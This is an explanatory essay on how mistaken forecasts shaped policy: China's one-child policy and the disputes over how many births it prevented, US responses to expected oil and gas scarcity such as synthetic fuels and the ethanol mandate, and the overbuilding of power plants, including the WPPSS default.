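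Wang, Dessalles and Chou later used Song's type of equation to test a policy that set a minimum gap between births but no limit on the number of children. With the birth and death rates of 1981, a gap of about three years and three months was enough to make the population shrink in the long run. The real gap would have had to be longer, because the model assumed that everyone would obey and that women would not make up for the delay by having children faster later on, but the rules of the 1970s already required four years.

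The government allowed a few places to try a two-child limit. Yicheng County, in Shanxi province, adopted one in the 1980s, along with late marriage and wide spacing between births. Critics of the one-child policy later cited Yicheng as evidence that fertility could fall smoothly under looser rules, without the sharp rise in the ratio of boys to girls seen elsewhere.

Goodkind is unconvinced, citing fieldwork by Yan Wei and Li Zhang, who found that enforcement in Yicheng was also highly coercive and that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s. Wang, Cai and colleagues reply that these birth rates cannot be right because they show no trace of the famine around 1960. Even with perfect statistics, one county chosen after officials lobbied for it would be weak evidence. Yicheng shows that a two-child limit need not produce a population explosion, but we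 can learn little from it about what purely voluntary family planning would have done.

### How many births did the policy prevent?

Chinese officials have long claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births. The number is based on a study that the birth planning agency itself commissioned in the late 1990s. According to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017), the agency's researchers extended the slow decline in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 as a straight line, which gave 28.4 births per thousand people in 1998, compared with an actual rate of 15.6. They then added up the gap for every year since 1970 and got 338 million births.

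In 2006 the minister in charge of the agency raised this to 400 million by the end of 2005. By 2009 officials counted from 1980 instead of 1970 but kept the same total, which credited the one-child policy with the results of the earlier campaign. The straight line was also a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. In 16 countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970, the average rate had fallen to about 22 per thousand by 1998 without any such policy.

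Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau writing in a private capacity, revived the 400 million figure in 2017 with a more careful method. He projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had declined like Vietnam's, or like the average of those 16 countries, and compared the results with the actual population. He estimated that the whole birth programme since 1970 had reduced China's population in 2015 by 360 to 520 million. Using the 16-country average, he attributed 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child policy.

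Goodkind's path for the 16 countries starts at 5.8 births per woman in 1970 and reaches 4.6 in 1980. China was already down to 2.8 in 1979. To credit the one-child policy with the whole gap after 1980, he has to suppose that without it fertility would have jumped from 2.8 to 4.6. He told Hvistendahl that he had assumed a jump to 4.0, but Wang, Cai and colleagues could reproduce his result only with 4.6. They then reran his projection with smaller jumps:

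| Births per woman assumed for 1980 without the one-child policy | Fewer people by 2015, 16-country path | Fewer people by 2015, Vietnam path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 (4.13 for Vietnam) | 379 million | 245 million |
| 4.0 | 305 million | 233 million |
| 3.5 | 239 million | 181 million |
| 3.0 | 173 million | 130 million |

The two sides disagree about how fertility would have changed from 1980 if the government had not moved to a one-child limit. Goodkind thinks it would have rebounded strongly, because couples had postponed births in the 1970s, the break-up of collective farms weakened enforcement and gave parents a reason to want more children, and the government allowed earlier marriage in 1980. Wang, Cai and colleagues think any rebound would have been mild and short. They also argue that the realistic alternative was to continue the limits of the 1970s, not to abandon birth planning.

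Wang, Cai and colleagues have the better case on the rebound. At the start of the American baby boom, fertility rose by less than half a birth per woman in a year, so a jump of 1.8 is hard to believe. The earlier marriages don't support Goodkind's argument much either. Officials relaxed the marriage rules because they mistakenly believed a one-child limit made late marriage unnecessary, and they would not have had that reason without the limit.

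Goodkind is more persuasive about the 1990s. Fertility fell from 2.2 to about 1.6 births per woman in the decade after a 1991 decree held local officials responsible for excess births, and China was then much poorer than other Asian countries were when they reached such low rates. His critics point to Thailand, where fertility followed a very similar path without coercion. Goodkind's own figures show that Thailand reached 1.5 only nine years after China, though with more than three times the income per head. Enforcement probably sped up the fall, but 400 million looks far too high. A figure between 100 and 250 million is easier to defend, although Wang, Cai and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce a reliable one.

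Even Goodkind's numbers are evidence against Song's forecast. Song projected that China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050 if women averaged three births each. Goodkind projects 2.16 billion on the 16-country path, with no compulsory birth planning after 1970. His projection passes 3 billion only if fertility falls as slowly as it did in India, and he treats that path as a high ceiling because Indians had less schooling. Song's forecast was therefore mainly a false alarm, rather than a sound warning that prompted a policy that averted the growth.

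### The harm

In 1983, doctors in China performed 20.7 million sterilisations, about two and a half times India's total for 1976–77, along with 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions. Officials confined women who resisted abortions or took them to operating rooms, though not all of the procedures were forced. In 1984 the government softened the rule, allowing most rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second. But after 1991 the fine for an unauthorised birth reached two to three times the average annual salary in many provinces. Some parents abandoned children they could not register, usually daughters, and foreigners later adopted about 120,000 of them.

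The one-child policy brought little further reduction in fertility at first. Whyte and his colleagues show that at least 70 percent of the decline since 1970 came before the policy, and that the fertility rate then fluctuated for most of the 1980s.

Normally no more than about 107 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's ratio rose above that in the mid-1980s and stood at 119 in 2009. The spread of ultrasound scans made sex-selective abortion possible for parents who preferred sons. Birth limits added pressure, since a couple allowed one child had only one chance of a son. Golley and a colleague projected that by 2030 between 18 and 48 million Chinese men might want to marry but be unable to find a wife.

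The policy also hastened the ageing of the population and left some parents childless after their only child died. Golley still gives it some credit for China's growth, because fewer children meant a larger share of people at work. By some estimates, this effect explains up to a quarter of the growth in income per head since the 1980s. However, the effect came from the whole decline in fertility, most of which happened in the 1970s.

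### Why the policy lasted until 2016

The Party presented the one-child policy in 1980 as an emergency measure that would last about 30 years. Fertility had dropped below replacement level by the early 1990s, and in 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing the policy out. A two-child limit replaced it on 1 January 2016.

The birth planning agency caused part of the delay because it was protecting its own survival. It refused to accept the low fertility recorded in the 2000 census and in its own surveys, and kept warning of a rebound. In 2007 the national statistics bureau broke with the agency and published a fertility rate of 1.6 for 2005. The claim that the policy had prevented 400 million births dates from these years, and the agency used it as evidence that it was still needed. Song had meanwhile become a State Councillor, and in 2010 he wrote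 the foreword to a book that attacked the policy's critics.

A second wrong forecast helped keep the policy in place. Yi Fuxian, whose work the 2010 book had criticised, recalled in the Taipei Times in 2023 that official projections suggested fertility would jump to 4.4 or 4.5 births per woman if all couples could have two children. No such jump occurred, even after the government raised the limit to three children in 2021 and began offering incentives to have them. Births fell from 10.62 million that year to 9.02 million in 2023, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). They rose to 9.54 million in 2024, then dropped to 7.92 million in 2025.

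China's population shrank by 3.39 million to 1.405 billion in 2025, with 11.31 million deaths, according to official statistics reported in Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). People aged 65 and over made up 15.9 percent of the population. There were still 111.5 boys born for every 100 girls, according to the health commission's annual bulletin, which Zhang summarises in *国家卫健委：2025年全年出生人口792万人* (2026).

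## What was done because oil and gas were expected to run out?

In the 1970s and again in the 2000s, American politicians expected oil and gas to become permanently scarce. Congress banned gas from new power plants, planned to spend as much as $88 billion on synthetic fuel, and later required fuel companies to blend billions of gallons of ethanol into gasoline. Today the United States produces more oil than ever. Yet M. King Hubbert, the geologist most closely associated with these fears, correctly predicted fourteen years in advance when American oil output would first peak.

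### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert worked for a research company owned by Shell. His talk to the American Petroleum Institute, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), started from the fact that output from a finite deposit begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of barrels produced per year against time, the area under the curve is the total number of barrels produced, so knowing the total limits the possible shapes of the curve.

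Hubbert estimated when US oil production would peak by counting squares on a graph, each representing 25 billion barrels. He adapted another geologist's survey to put the recoverable total at 150 billion barrels, so the area under the production curve had to equal six squares. Producers had already extracted two squares' worth, and output was still rising. The remaining four had to cover both the rest of the rise and a long decline, which put the peak at about 1965. Hubbert calculated that even if the total were 50 billion barrels higher, the equivalent of eight more East Texas oil fields, the peak would move only to about 1970.

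The logistic equation is the usual way to write such a bell-shaped curve:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = rQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{U}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the oil produced so far, $U$ is the total that producers will ever recover, and $r$ is the growth rate in the early years, when $Q$ is tiny compared with $U$. Output peaks when half the oil is gone, at $rU/4$ barrels a year. If producers have already extracted $Q_0$ barrels, the number of years left until the peak is

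$$\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{U}{Q_0} - 1\right).$$

By the start of 1956, American producers had extracted 52.5 billion barrels. With $r$ at 7 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Recoverable total (billion barrels) | Year of peak | Output at peak (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | 7.2 |
| 200 | 1970 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 1983 | 19 |
| 590 | 1989 | 28 |

Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives 6 percent for both of Hubbert's curves. That figure can't be right for the smaller curve, which would then peak below the output American wells had already reached in 1955.

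The last two rows use the much larger totals that Hubbert's critics believed in. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists a 1961 Senate committee estimate of 407 to 507 billion barrels, and a figure of 590 billion that a US Geological Survey official called conservative in 1962. Nearly tripling the total, from 200 to 590 billion, delays the peak by less than two decades, because steady growth uses up even a huge stock quickly. But the date also depends on future demand. The last row has the United States producing 28 million barrels a day, far more than it has ever consumed. With that much oil in the ground, growth would probably have slowed for lack of buyers, and the peak would have come much later.

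### What the curve got right and wrong

American oil output peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert's curve for a total of 200 billion barrels had correctly put the peak in that year, although he thought a smaller total, with a peak in 1965, was more likely. The forecast was still remarkable, and it embarrassed the Geological Survey, whose estimates had implied decades of growth.

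Output then fell for most of four decades, to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008. It recovered when companies learned to drill sideways through shale and crack the rock with high-pressure water. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), output reached a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025 and should average 13.8 million in 2026. The 200-billion-barrel curve in the table gives less than 1 million barrels a day for 2025.

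Hubbert's other forecasts did worse. He expected American natural gas production to peak around 1970 at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year, and producers now extract more than two and a half times that. For world oil, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a peak around 2000 at two and a half times the output of 1956, or between 35 and 40 million barrels a day. World supply was 105.4 million barrels a day in October 2026, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That figure includes some liquids besides crude oil, but they account for only a small part of the gap.

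Hubbert's 1956 paper included evidence that oil production could peak more than once. Production in Illinois had peaked around 1910 and declined for 25 years. Then geologists began using seismographs to find oil hidden under glacial deposits, and output rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert even expected a third cycle in Illinois, but for the whole country he drew a curve with a single peak. He thought better recovery methods would slow the decline after the peak without much changing its date. That was true of the 1970 peak, but he did not allow for a second one. His total counted only the oil that producers could extract with the methods of the day, so it would grow if the methods improved or the price rose enough to pay for harder drilling.

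AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* points out that Hubbert never said oil was about to run out. A peak is when supply is greatest, with half the oil still in the ground. Politicians often did not clearly distinguish between a peak and running out.

### Carter's warning and the ban on gas

In a televised speech in April 1977, President Jimmy Carter told Americans that the oil and gas they relied on were running out. He expected world demand for oil to overtake production in the 1980s. If consumption kept growing at 5 percent a year, he said, the world could use up all its proven oil reserves by the end of that decade.

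The last claim was a projection, but it was alarming mainly because "proven reserves" sounds to a layperson like all the oil left in the world. The term covers only the oil that companies have already located and can extract profitably, and companies keep adding to it by exploring. By 1990 the reported world total was considerably higher than in 1977, although some of the increase came from exporting countries' unverified revisions.

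Congress passed the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act in 1978. It barred new power plants from using oil or natural gas as their main fuel, and required them to be able to run on coal or another alternative. It also restricted the use of oil and gas in large industrial boilers. Officials could grant exemptions.

The gas shortage behind the Act was real, since suppliers had cut off some customers in the mid-1970s. But price controls were a main cause. For years the federal government had capped the price of gas sold across state lines, which encouraged people to use it and discouraged companies from drilling for more. On the day Carter signed the Fuel Use Act, which restricted gas as though the shortage were permanent, he also signed a law that began to phase out those controls.

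Demand for gas then fell, and a surplus lasted for much of the 1980s. In 1981 Congress exempted existing power plants from the prohibitions, though their owners could accept restrictions voluntarily (*Coal Conversion*, 1983). In May 1987 it also repealed the ban for new plants. The House committee expected savings from letting customers choose the cheapest fuel (*Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978 amendments*, 1987).

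Most of the large plants that utilities completed in the 1980s for round-the-clock power ran on coal or uranium. The Act was not responsible for all of them, because utilities had ordered many before 1978, gas was expensive around 1980, and efficient gas turbines were still in development. Utilities had also overestimated demand for electricity. But a coal plant emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a modern gas plant and can run for half a century, so wherever the ban did lead utilities to choose coal, the extra emissions continued long after Congress lifted it.

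### Half a million barrels a day by 1987

The Iranian revolution of 1979 brought gasoline shortages and another jump in the oil price. In June 1980 Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make oil and gas from coal and from shale rock that releases oil when heated. The Congressional Research Service (1983) gives the Act's production goals as 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* puts the planned government commitment at $88 billion, and Congress initially provided about $15 billion.

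According to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation*, part of the urgency came from an assumption that the world's oil was nearly exhausted. The Foundation opposes most government intervention in markets, but its account fits what Carter had told the public. The plan also depended on oil staying expensive, because synthetic fuel cost far more to make than crude cost to pump.

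Instead, the price fell, and companies cancelled or postponed one project after another. Resources' *Synfuels* (1983) reports that only two large plants were under construction at the start of 1983. One would turn North Dakota coal into gas equivalent to 22,000 barrels of oil a day, and the other would extract 10,000 barrels a day from Colorado shale. Both had received government help before the Corporation existed. The Congressional Research Service thought that reaching even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

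A government review, *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, found that the Corporation's first two contracts would yield 9,500 barrels a day, about 2 percent of the 1987 goal. The Corporation planned to award up to $14.8 billion to about a dozen projects with a combined output of 132,000 barrels a day. If every project had worked, it would have committed most of its money to reach about a quarter of the goal, at roughly $112,000 per barrel of daily capacity.

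The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that by June 1985 a worldwide oil glut had led opponents to question whether the country needed a large synthetic fuel programme. They also complained about the Corporation's high administrative costs and slow progress. President Reagan signed a law abolishing the Corporation that December. It closed in April 1986, although the law that created it had said it would last until at least September 1992.

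Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* puts much of the blame on the law, which required a set quantity of fuel by a set date and put research second. That seems right, because a production target only made sense if the price forecast was correct, whereas research could have shown which processes worked and the government could then have waited until prices justified using them. Taxpayers were lucky that the Corporation was slow, because most of the planned money was still unspent when the forecast proved wrong. They still bore some losses, because the owners of the North Dakota plant defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan of about $1.5 billion in 1985.

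### The second alarm and the ethanol mandate

Oil became expensive again in the 2000s. *Peaking of World Oil Production* (2005), a report that Robert Hirsch led for the US Department of Energy, warned of an "unprecedented risk management problem". Hirsch's team emphasised that the date of a world peak was difficult to forecast, and considered what would happen if governments started a crash programme to prepare at different times. If they started at the peak, the world would be short of liquid fuel for two decades or more. If they started ten years earlier, there would still be a shortfall for about a decade, and only starting twenty years earlier might avoid one. The team reasoned that preparing too early would waste some money, but preparing too late would do severe economic damage.

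The argument is attractive because it doesn't need a precise date, but it assumes a crash programme would be necessary. Output of conventional crude levelled off for some years after about 2005. High prices then made shale worth drilling, and private companies filled much of the gap without a crash programme.

Bartlett presented Hirsch's findings to the House of Representatives in a 2005 speech, *Peak Oil*, but it is hard to connect them to a particular law. In 2007 Congress greatly expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires fuel companies to use set amounts of biofuel. Its supporters talked mostly about dependence on imports, farm incomes and climate change, reasons they would have had without any forecast of a peak.

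The mandate depended much more on a forecast about technology. Its goal was 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2022, according to The Counter, a food news site. The law required 16 billion of those gallons to be cellulosic fuel, made from stalks, grasses and wood instead of grain. Hardly any was produced commercially in 2007. Companies found the tough plant material hard to break down cheaply, and regulators had to cut the requirement every year. In 2022 the requirement was about 0.6 billion gallons, 4 percent of the original figure, and suppliers met it mostly with gas from landfills and farm waste.

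Congress created a large corn ethanol programme in the hope of getting a cellulosic one. Corn ethanol was meant to be the smaller part of the final total, but it filled about 87 percent of the mandate up to the early 2020s, according to *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022).

### Does corn ethanol help the climate?

The law requires corn ethanol from new facilities to cause at least 20 percent less greenhouse gas than gasoline over its life cycle. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that this ethanol would narrowly meet the requirement, causing 21 percent less by 2022. Lark and colleagues tested that projection against what farmers did between 2008 and 2016.

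"Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard" estimated what corn would have cost without the standard's 2007 expansion, and used the price difference to work out how planting had changed. It found that the expansion raised corn prices by about 30 percent and added 2.1 million hectares of cropland. Ploughing up grassland releases carbon from soil and roots, and keeping old fields in use prevents them from storing more. The paper put the total from both at 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Spread over 30 years and 20.8 billion litres of extra ethanol a year, this comes to 637 grams per litre. The paper then added nitrous oxide from the extra fertiliser.

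The two effects come to 38.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel, the unit regulators use. The EPA had expected changes in American land use to reduce emissions by 3.8 grams. Replacing the EPA's figure with 38.7 raises its estimate of ethanol's emissions from 73.2 grams to 115.7, which is 24 percent above gasoline. The same substitution puts ethanol 12.5 percent above gasoline in California's accounting system and 3 percent below it in a widely used model from Argonne National Laboratory.

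In *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, Alarcon Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022) objected to the price estimate because corn prices and ethanol demand rose together in 2006–2010, the period Lark's group used, but showed almost no correlation over 2006–2021. Corn prices followed crude oil prices much more closely. They also argued that the corn prices Lark's group assumed for a world without the mandate would have been below farmers' costs in eight of eleven years, and that other models gave lower estimates of emissions from American land.

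In *Reply to Falconi et al*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) said that simple correlations cannot show what prices would have been without the mandate. A second method that did not depend on any particular period gave them the same result. Their assumed prices covered the cost of running a farm each year, which is what matters when a farmer decides what to plant. They also said that their price and land estimates were within the range of other studies, and that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of how much carbon each converted hectare releases.

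In another critique, *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"* (2022), Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues accused Lark's group of counting nitrous oxide twice. Lark's group answered in *Reply to Taheripour et al* that they had replaced the EPA's figure for land-use change rather than adding a second one.

Lark's group makes the stronger argument about correlation, since droughts, harvests and oil prices all move the price of corn and can hide the effect of a mandate. But their own estimate of the price increase, allowing for error, ranges from 5 to 70 percent, and the carbon released per hectare is still disputed. If the true land and fertiliser emissions were half their estimate, corn ethanol's total emissions would range from about 24 percent below gasoline's in the Argonne model to 3 percent above in the EPA's. It is therefore uncertain whether ethanol emits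 more than gasoline, and whether it achieves the 20 percent saving that the law requires.

### Gas terminals that changed direction

The same fear of scarcity led companies to build terminals for importing liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. In 2003 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the United States needed a major expansion of import capacity. Cheniere opened a large import terminal at Sabine Pass, Louisiana, in 2008, just as shale drilling began to supply the American market with large amounts of cheap gas.

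The import business collapsed, but Cheniere kept the docks, storage tanks and pipeline connections and added equipment to liquefy American gas. Its first export cargo left Sabine Pass in February 2016. Several other import terminals made the same change, and by 2023 the United States was the world's largest exporter of liquefied gas. Correcting the mistake by converting the terminals cost billions of dollars, but investors bore most of the loss, and no law obliged them to keep importing. Ethanol producers and corn growers, by contrast, had a legal mandate to defend after the forecast about cellulosic fuel failed.

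### Running out and being cut off

Politics caused both of the great oil shocks of the 1970s. Arab exporters cut off shipments to the United States in 1973, and a revolution disrupted production in Iran in 1979. Neither event changed how much oil was in the ground. A country that fears running out of oil needs a permanent substitute, but emergency stocks and ways to use less are what it needs if it fears being cut off. Carter's government confused these two problems, and its very expensive synthetic fuel programme addressed exhaustion when the actual problem was interrupted supply.

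Congress had already passed two more useful measures in 1975. The first set fuel-economy standards that required new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, about twice the level of the mid-1970s. Efficient cars are valuable whether oil is running out, temporarily unavailable or expensive. A National Research Council committee estimated in 2002 that without the improvement in fuel economy since the 1970s, Americans would have been using 2.8 million more barrels of oil a day. That is more than the Synthetic Fuels Corporation was ever supposed to produce, although high fuel prices account for some of the saving. The standards also encouraged a shift to smaller, lighter cars, which most of the committee's members thought had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993.

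The second measure was the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stock of crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf coast. It would be almost useless if the world were running out of oil, but it can help a great deal in a disruption lasting weeks or months. Governments had a chance to test this in 2026, when a war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February. The IEA (2026) reported that oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, soon fell to less than 10 percent of normal, and called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. On 11 March the Agency's members, most of them oil-importing countries, agreed to release 400 million barrels from their stocks.

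World output from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. The 400 million barrels were enough to cover a loss of that size for 50 days, but would have supplied the whole world for only about four. Oil that is merely cut off can come back within months. By October, exports from the Gulf were recovering, and supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. Cui (2026), in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, reports that the IEA expects output to reach 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027, above its pre-war level.

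Record domestic production did not protect Americans from the shock. The main US oil price rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 from January to August 2026, because American producers and refiners buy and sell in a world market. Shale had disproved the forecast that American output would only decline, but the closure of a distant strait could still hurt the country.

The release also left the American reserve badly depleted. It held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, just above its record low of August 1982, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). In 1982 the government was still filling the caverns for the first time. A federal watchdog warned in October that the reserve was ageing and had no target size, according to Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026). Officials therefore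 have no agreed level to rebuild it to before the next disruption.

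## What happened when power plants were built for demand that never came?

Until the early 1970s, American electricity use roughly doubled every ten years, and utilities ordered power plants as if this would continue. Growth in demand then slowed. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors, and a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. French planners overestimated demand just as badly, but France finished its reactors and got decades of low-carbon power from them. The expected boom in reactors also convinced several governments that uranium would run short, so they separated plutonium to fuel a new type of reactor. Hundreds of tonnes of it are still in storage.

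### A thousand reactors by 2000

American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade, since the industry began, according to GAO's *Electricity Planning* (1980). The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that utilities had mostly planned by assuming that past trends would continue. This worked for a long time because new plants were larger and more efficient than old ones, so prices fell and customers used more. In the 1970s, rising fuel and construction costs pushed prices up instead.

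*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts growth at 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6 percent from 1973 to 1982. Most utilities in the early 1970s made no allowance for prices or economic growth in their forecasts. Large coal and nuclear plants took 8 to 14 years to complete, so utilities had to decide about ten years ahead. Over ten years the two growth rates give

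$$1.071^{10} \approx 1.99, \qquad 1.026^{10} \approx 1.29.$$

A utility that planned for the first rate would double its capacity, but at the second rate it would need only 29 percent more. It would have overestimated demand by about 54 percent and planned more than three times as much new capacity as it needed.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency responsible for developing nuclear power, expected reactors to supply much of the growth. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt, so a forecast in gigawatts roughly equals the number of reactors expected. In 1972 the AEC forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts for 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. GAO (1979) lists the official estimates that followed, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, gives the lowest cases for 1974 and 1975.

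| Year of official forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 2000 (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 825 to 1,500 |
| 1974 | 1,090, with a lowest case of 850 |
| 1975 | 625 in the lowest case |
| 1976 | 450 to 800 |
| 1979 | 300 to 380 |
| Actual capacity in 2000 | about 98 |

The AEC had earlier made the opposite mistake, forecasting too little nuclear capacity. In 1962 it projected 40 gigawatts for 1980, but the country already had 52 at the start of 1979. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, which soon made the 1962 projection look too low and probably encouraged the AEC to believe much higher ones.

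The boom ended in 1974, when demand for electricity fell and inflation made it hard for utilities to raise money. By the end of that September, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame, happened more than four years later. Utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

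Slower growth in electricity demand was hard to accept, even after several years of it. In May 1979 the GAO warned Congress that limiting nuclear power would probably lead to serious electricity shortages in the 1980s unless the country severely restrained demand or found other fuels. It expected demand to grow by about 4.5 percent a year until 1990. It also assumed that power plants would stop burning oil and gas by 2000, partly because the Fuel Use Act required it. No national shortage followed. By 1982 utilities had 33 percent more capacity than they needed at peak demand, up from 21 percent in 1973. They had built plants for demand that never came, and they now face the same risk with AI data centres.

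Forecasts of total energy use went wrong in the same way. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, reviewed forecasts that assumed historical growth would continue. On average, they put American consumption in 2000 at 192 quadrillion British thermal units. Lane thought 120 to 150 more likely. The actual figure was about 99. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, had described a scenario with no growth in energy use, in which consumption in 2000 would be 100. Lane left it out of the average for conservation-minded forecasts. The Foundation had presented the scenario as a real break with how Americans were used to living, so it was closer to a policy proposal than a forecast.

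### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known prediction about nuclear power had little to do with these plans. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Defenders of the industry later claimed that Strauss meant fusion, which the AEC was secretly researching. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects this in the agency's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and a few days after the speech he repeated the prediction when radio reporters asked about "commercial power from atomic piles", meaning fission reactors.

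But Strauss had also told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not make predictions. Utilities disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland's electric company called it "a myth", because even free fuel would remove only a small part of a customer's bill. The phrase is a poor example of a forecast that drove policy, although supporters of nuclear power in the Pacific Northwest still liked to repeat it in the 1960s.

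### Five reactors in Washington State

Dams on the Columbia River gave the Northwest the cheapest electricity in the country. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold this power to local utilities but could not legally build its own plants. From 1966 its administrators warned that the region would soon run out of good places for dams. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan to build 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants by 1990, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, now the region's planning body.

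The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), which 17 local utilities had founded in 1957, agreed to build five of the reactors. Its only experience was with one small dam and a generating station attached to a government reactor. For the first three plants, Bonneville took on the financial risk by crediting utilities for their share of the cost and recovering the money through its general rates. New tax rules in 1972 prevented this arrangement for later plants, so utilities had to back plants 4 and 5 themselves.

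They were willing to do so because they expected a shortage. The main regional forecast came from a consortium called the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee, which added up its members' forecasts and sent the total to Bonneville. Many members were too small to employ forecasters and submitted numbers that Bonneville had prepared for them, so the forecast Bonneville received was partly its own.

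A total built from more than 115 separate forecasts ought to be fairly reliable, because some errors should cancel out. That only works if the errors are independent. If each of $n$ forecasts has a typical error $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two errors, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With 115 independent forecasts, this is 9 percent of $\sigma$. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it is 71 percent, and adding more forecasts barely reduces it. Many of the Northwest's utilities shared a forecaster, and nearly all of them extended recent growth in a straight line, so their errors were probably strongly correlated.

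Financial History (2022) compares the committee's successive forecasts for 1981–82 with what the region used:

| Year of forecast | Average power needed in 1981–82 (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 |
| 1977 | 17,789 |
| 1981 | 16,105 |
| Actual use | 15,105 |

The 1974 forecast was 27 percent too high, although it was for only seven years ahead. The excess of about 4,100 megawatts was much more than the 2,500 megawatts that plants 4 and 5 could have produced together, even running continuously.

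On 24 June 1976 Donald Hodel, Bonneville's administrator, issued a "notice of insufficiency", warning utilities that Bonneville might be unable to meet the growth in their demand by the mid-1980s unless it acquired new sources of power. One official later compared Bonneville to the Godfather making an offer nobody could refuse. Most small utilities depended on Bonneville and took the notice as an instruction to sign up for the new plants.

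In July, 88 public utilities signed take-or-pay contracts for plants 4 and 5. The contracts obliged them to pay even if WPPSS never finished the plants or nobody needed the power. WPPSS and Bonneville refused to let a court test the contracts first, as other states had done. Shortly before the deadline, an engineering firm had reported to Bonneville that saving a given amount of electricity could cost as little as a sixth as much as generating it in nuclear plants. Bonneville held the report back until October, after its conclusions had leaked, and then attacked it.

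WPPSS's cost estimate for all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. WPPSS stopped work on plants 4 and 5 that year and abandoned them in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts, so they did not have to repay the debt. WPPSS defaulted in August, which was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

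### How much was the forecast to blame?

The forecast explains why utilities wanted plants they turned out not to need, but not why the plants cost almost five times as much as planned. WPPSS designed them while building them, and repeatedly had to stop and alter finished work. It also put off charging customers until the plants were running, so it had to borrow to pay interest on its earlier bonds. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest.

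Delays add more to the cost of a power plant when interest rates are high. A dollar borrowed at 5 percent and left unpaid for ten years becomes a debt of $1.63, while at 10 percent it becomes $2.59. By 1981, WPPSS was paying more than 10 percent to borrow for plants that were years behind schedule.

The overruns also helped to make the demand forecast wrong. To cover the cost of the first three plants, Bonneville raised its wholesale rates by 107 percent in December 1979 and by another 61 percent in July 1981, which more than tripled the price of power. After two more increases, power cost over six times as much as it had before the first. Customers used less, so the plants helped to reduce the demand they were meant to meet, though the recession of the early 1980s would have reduced it anyway.

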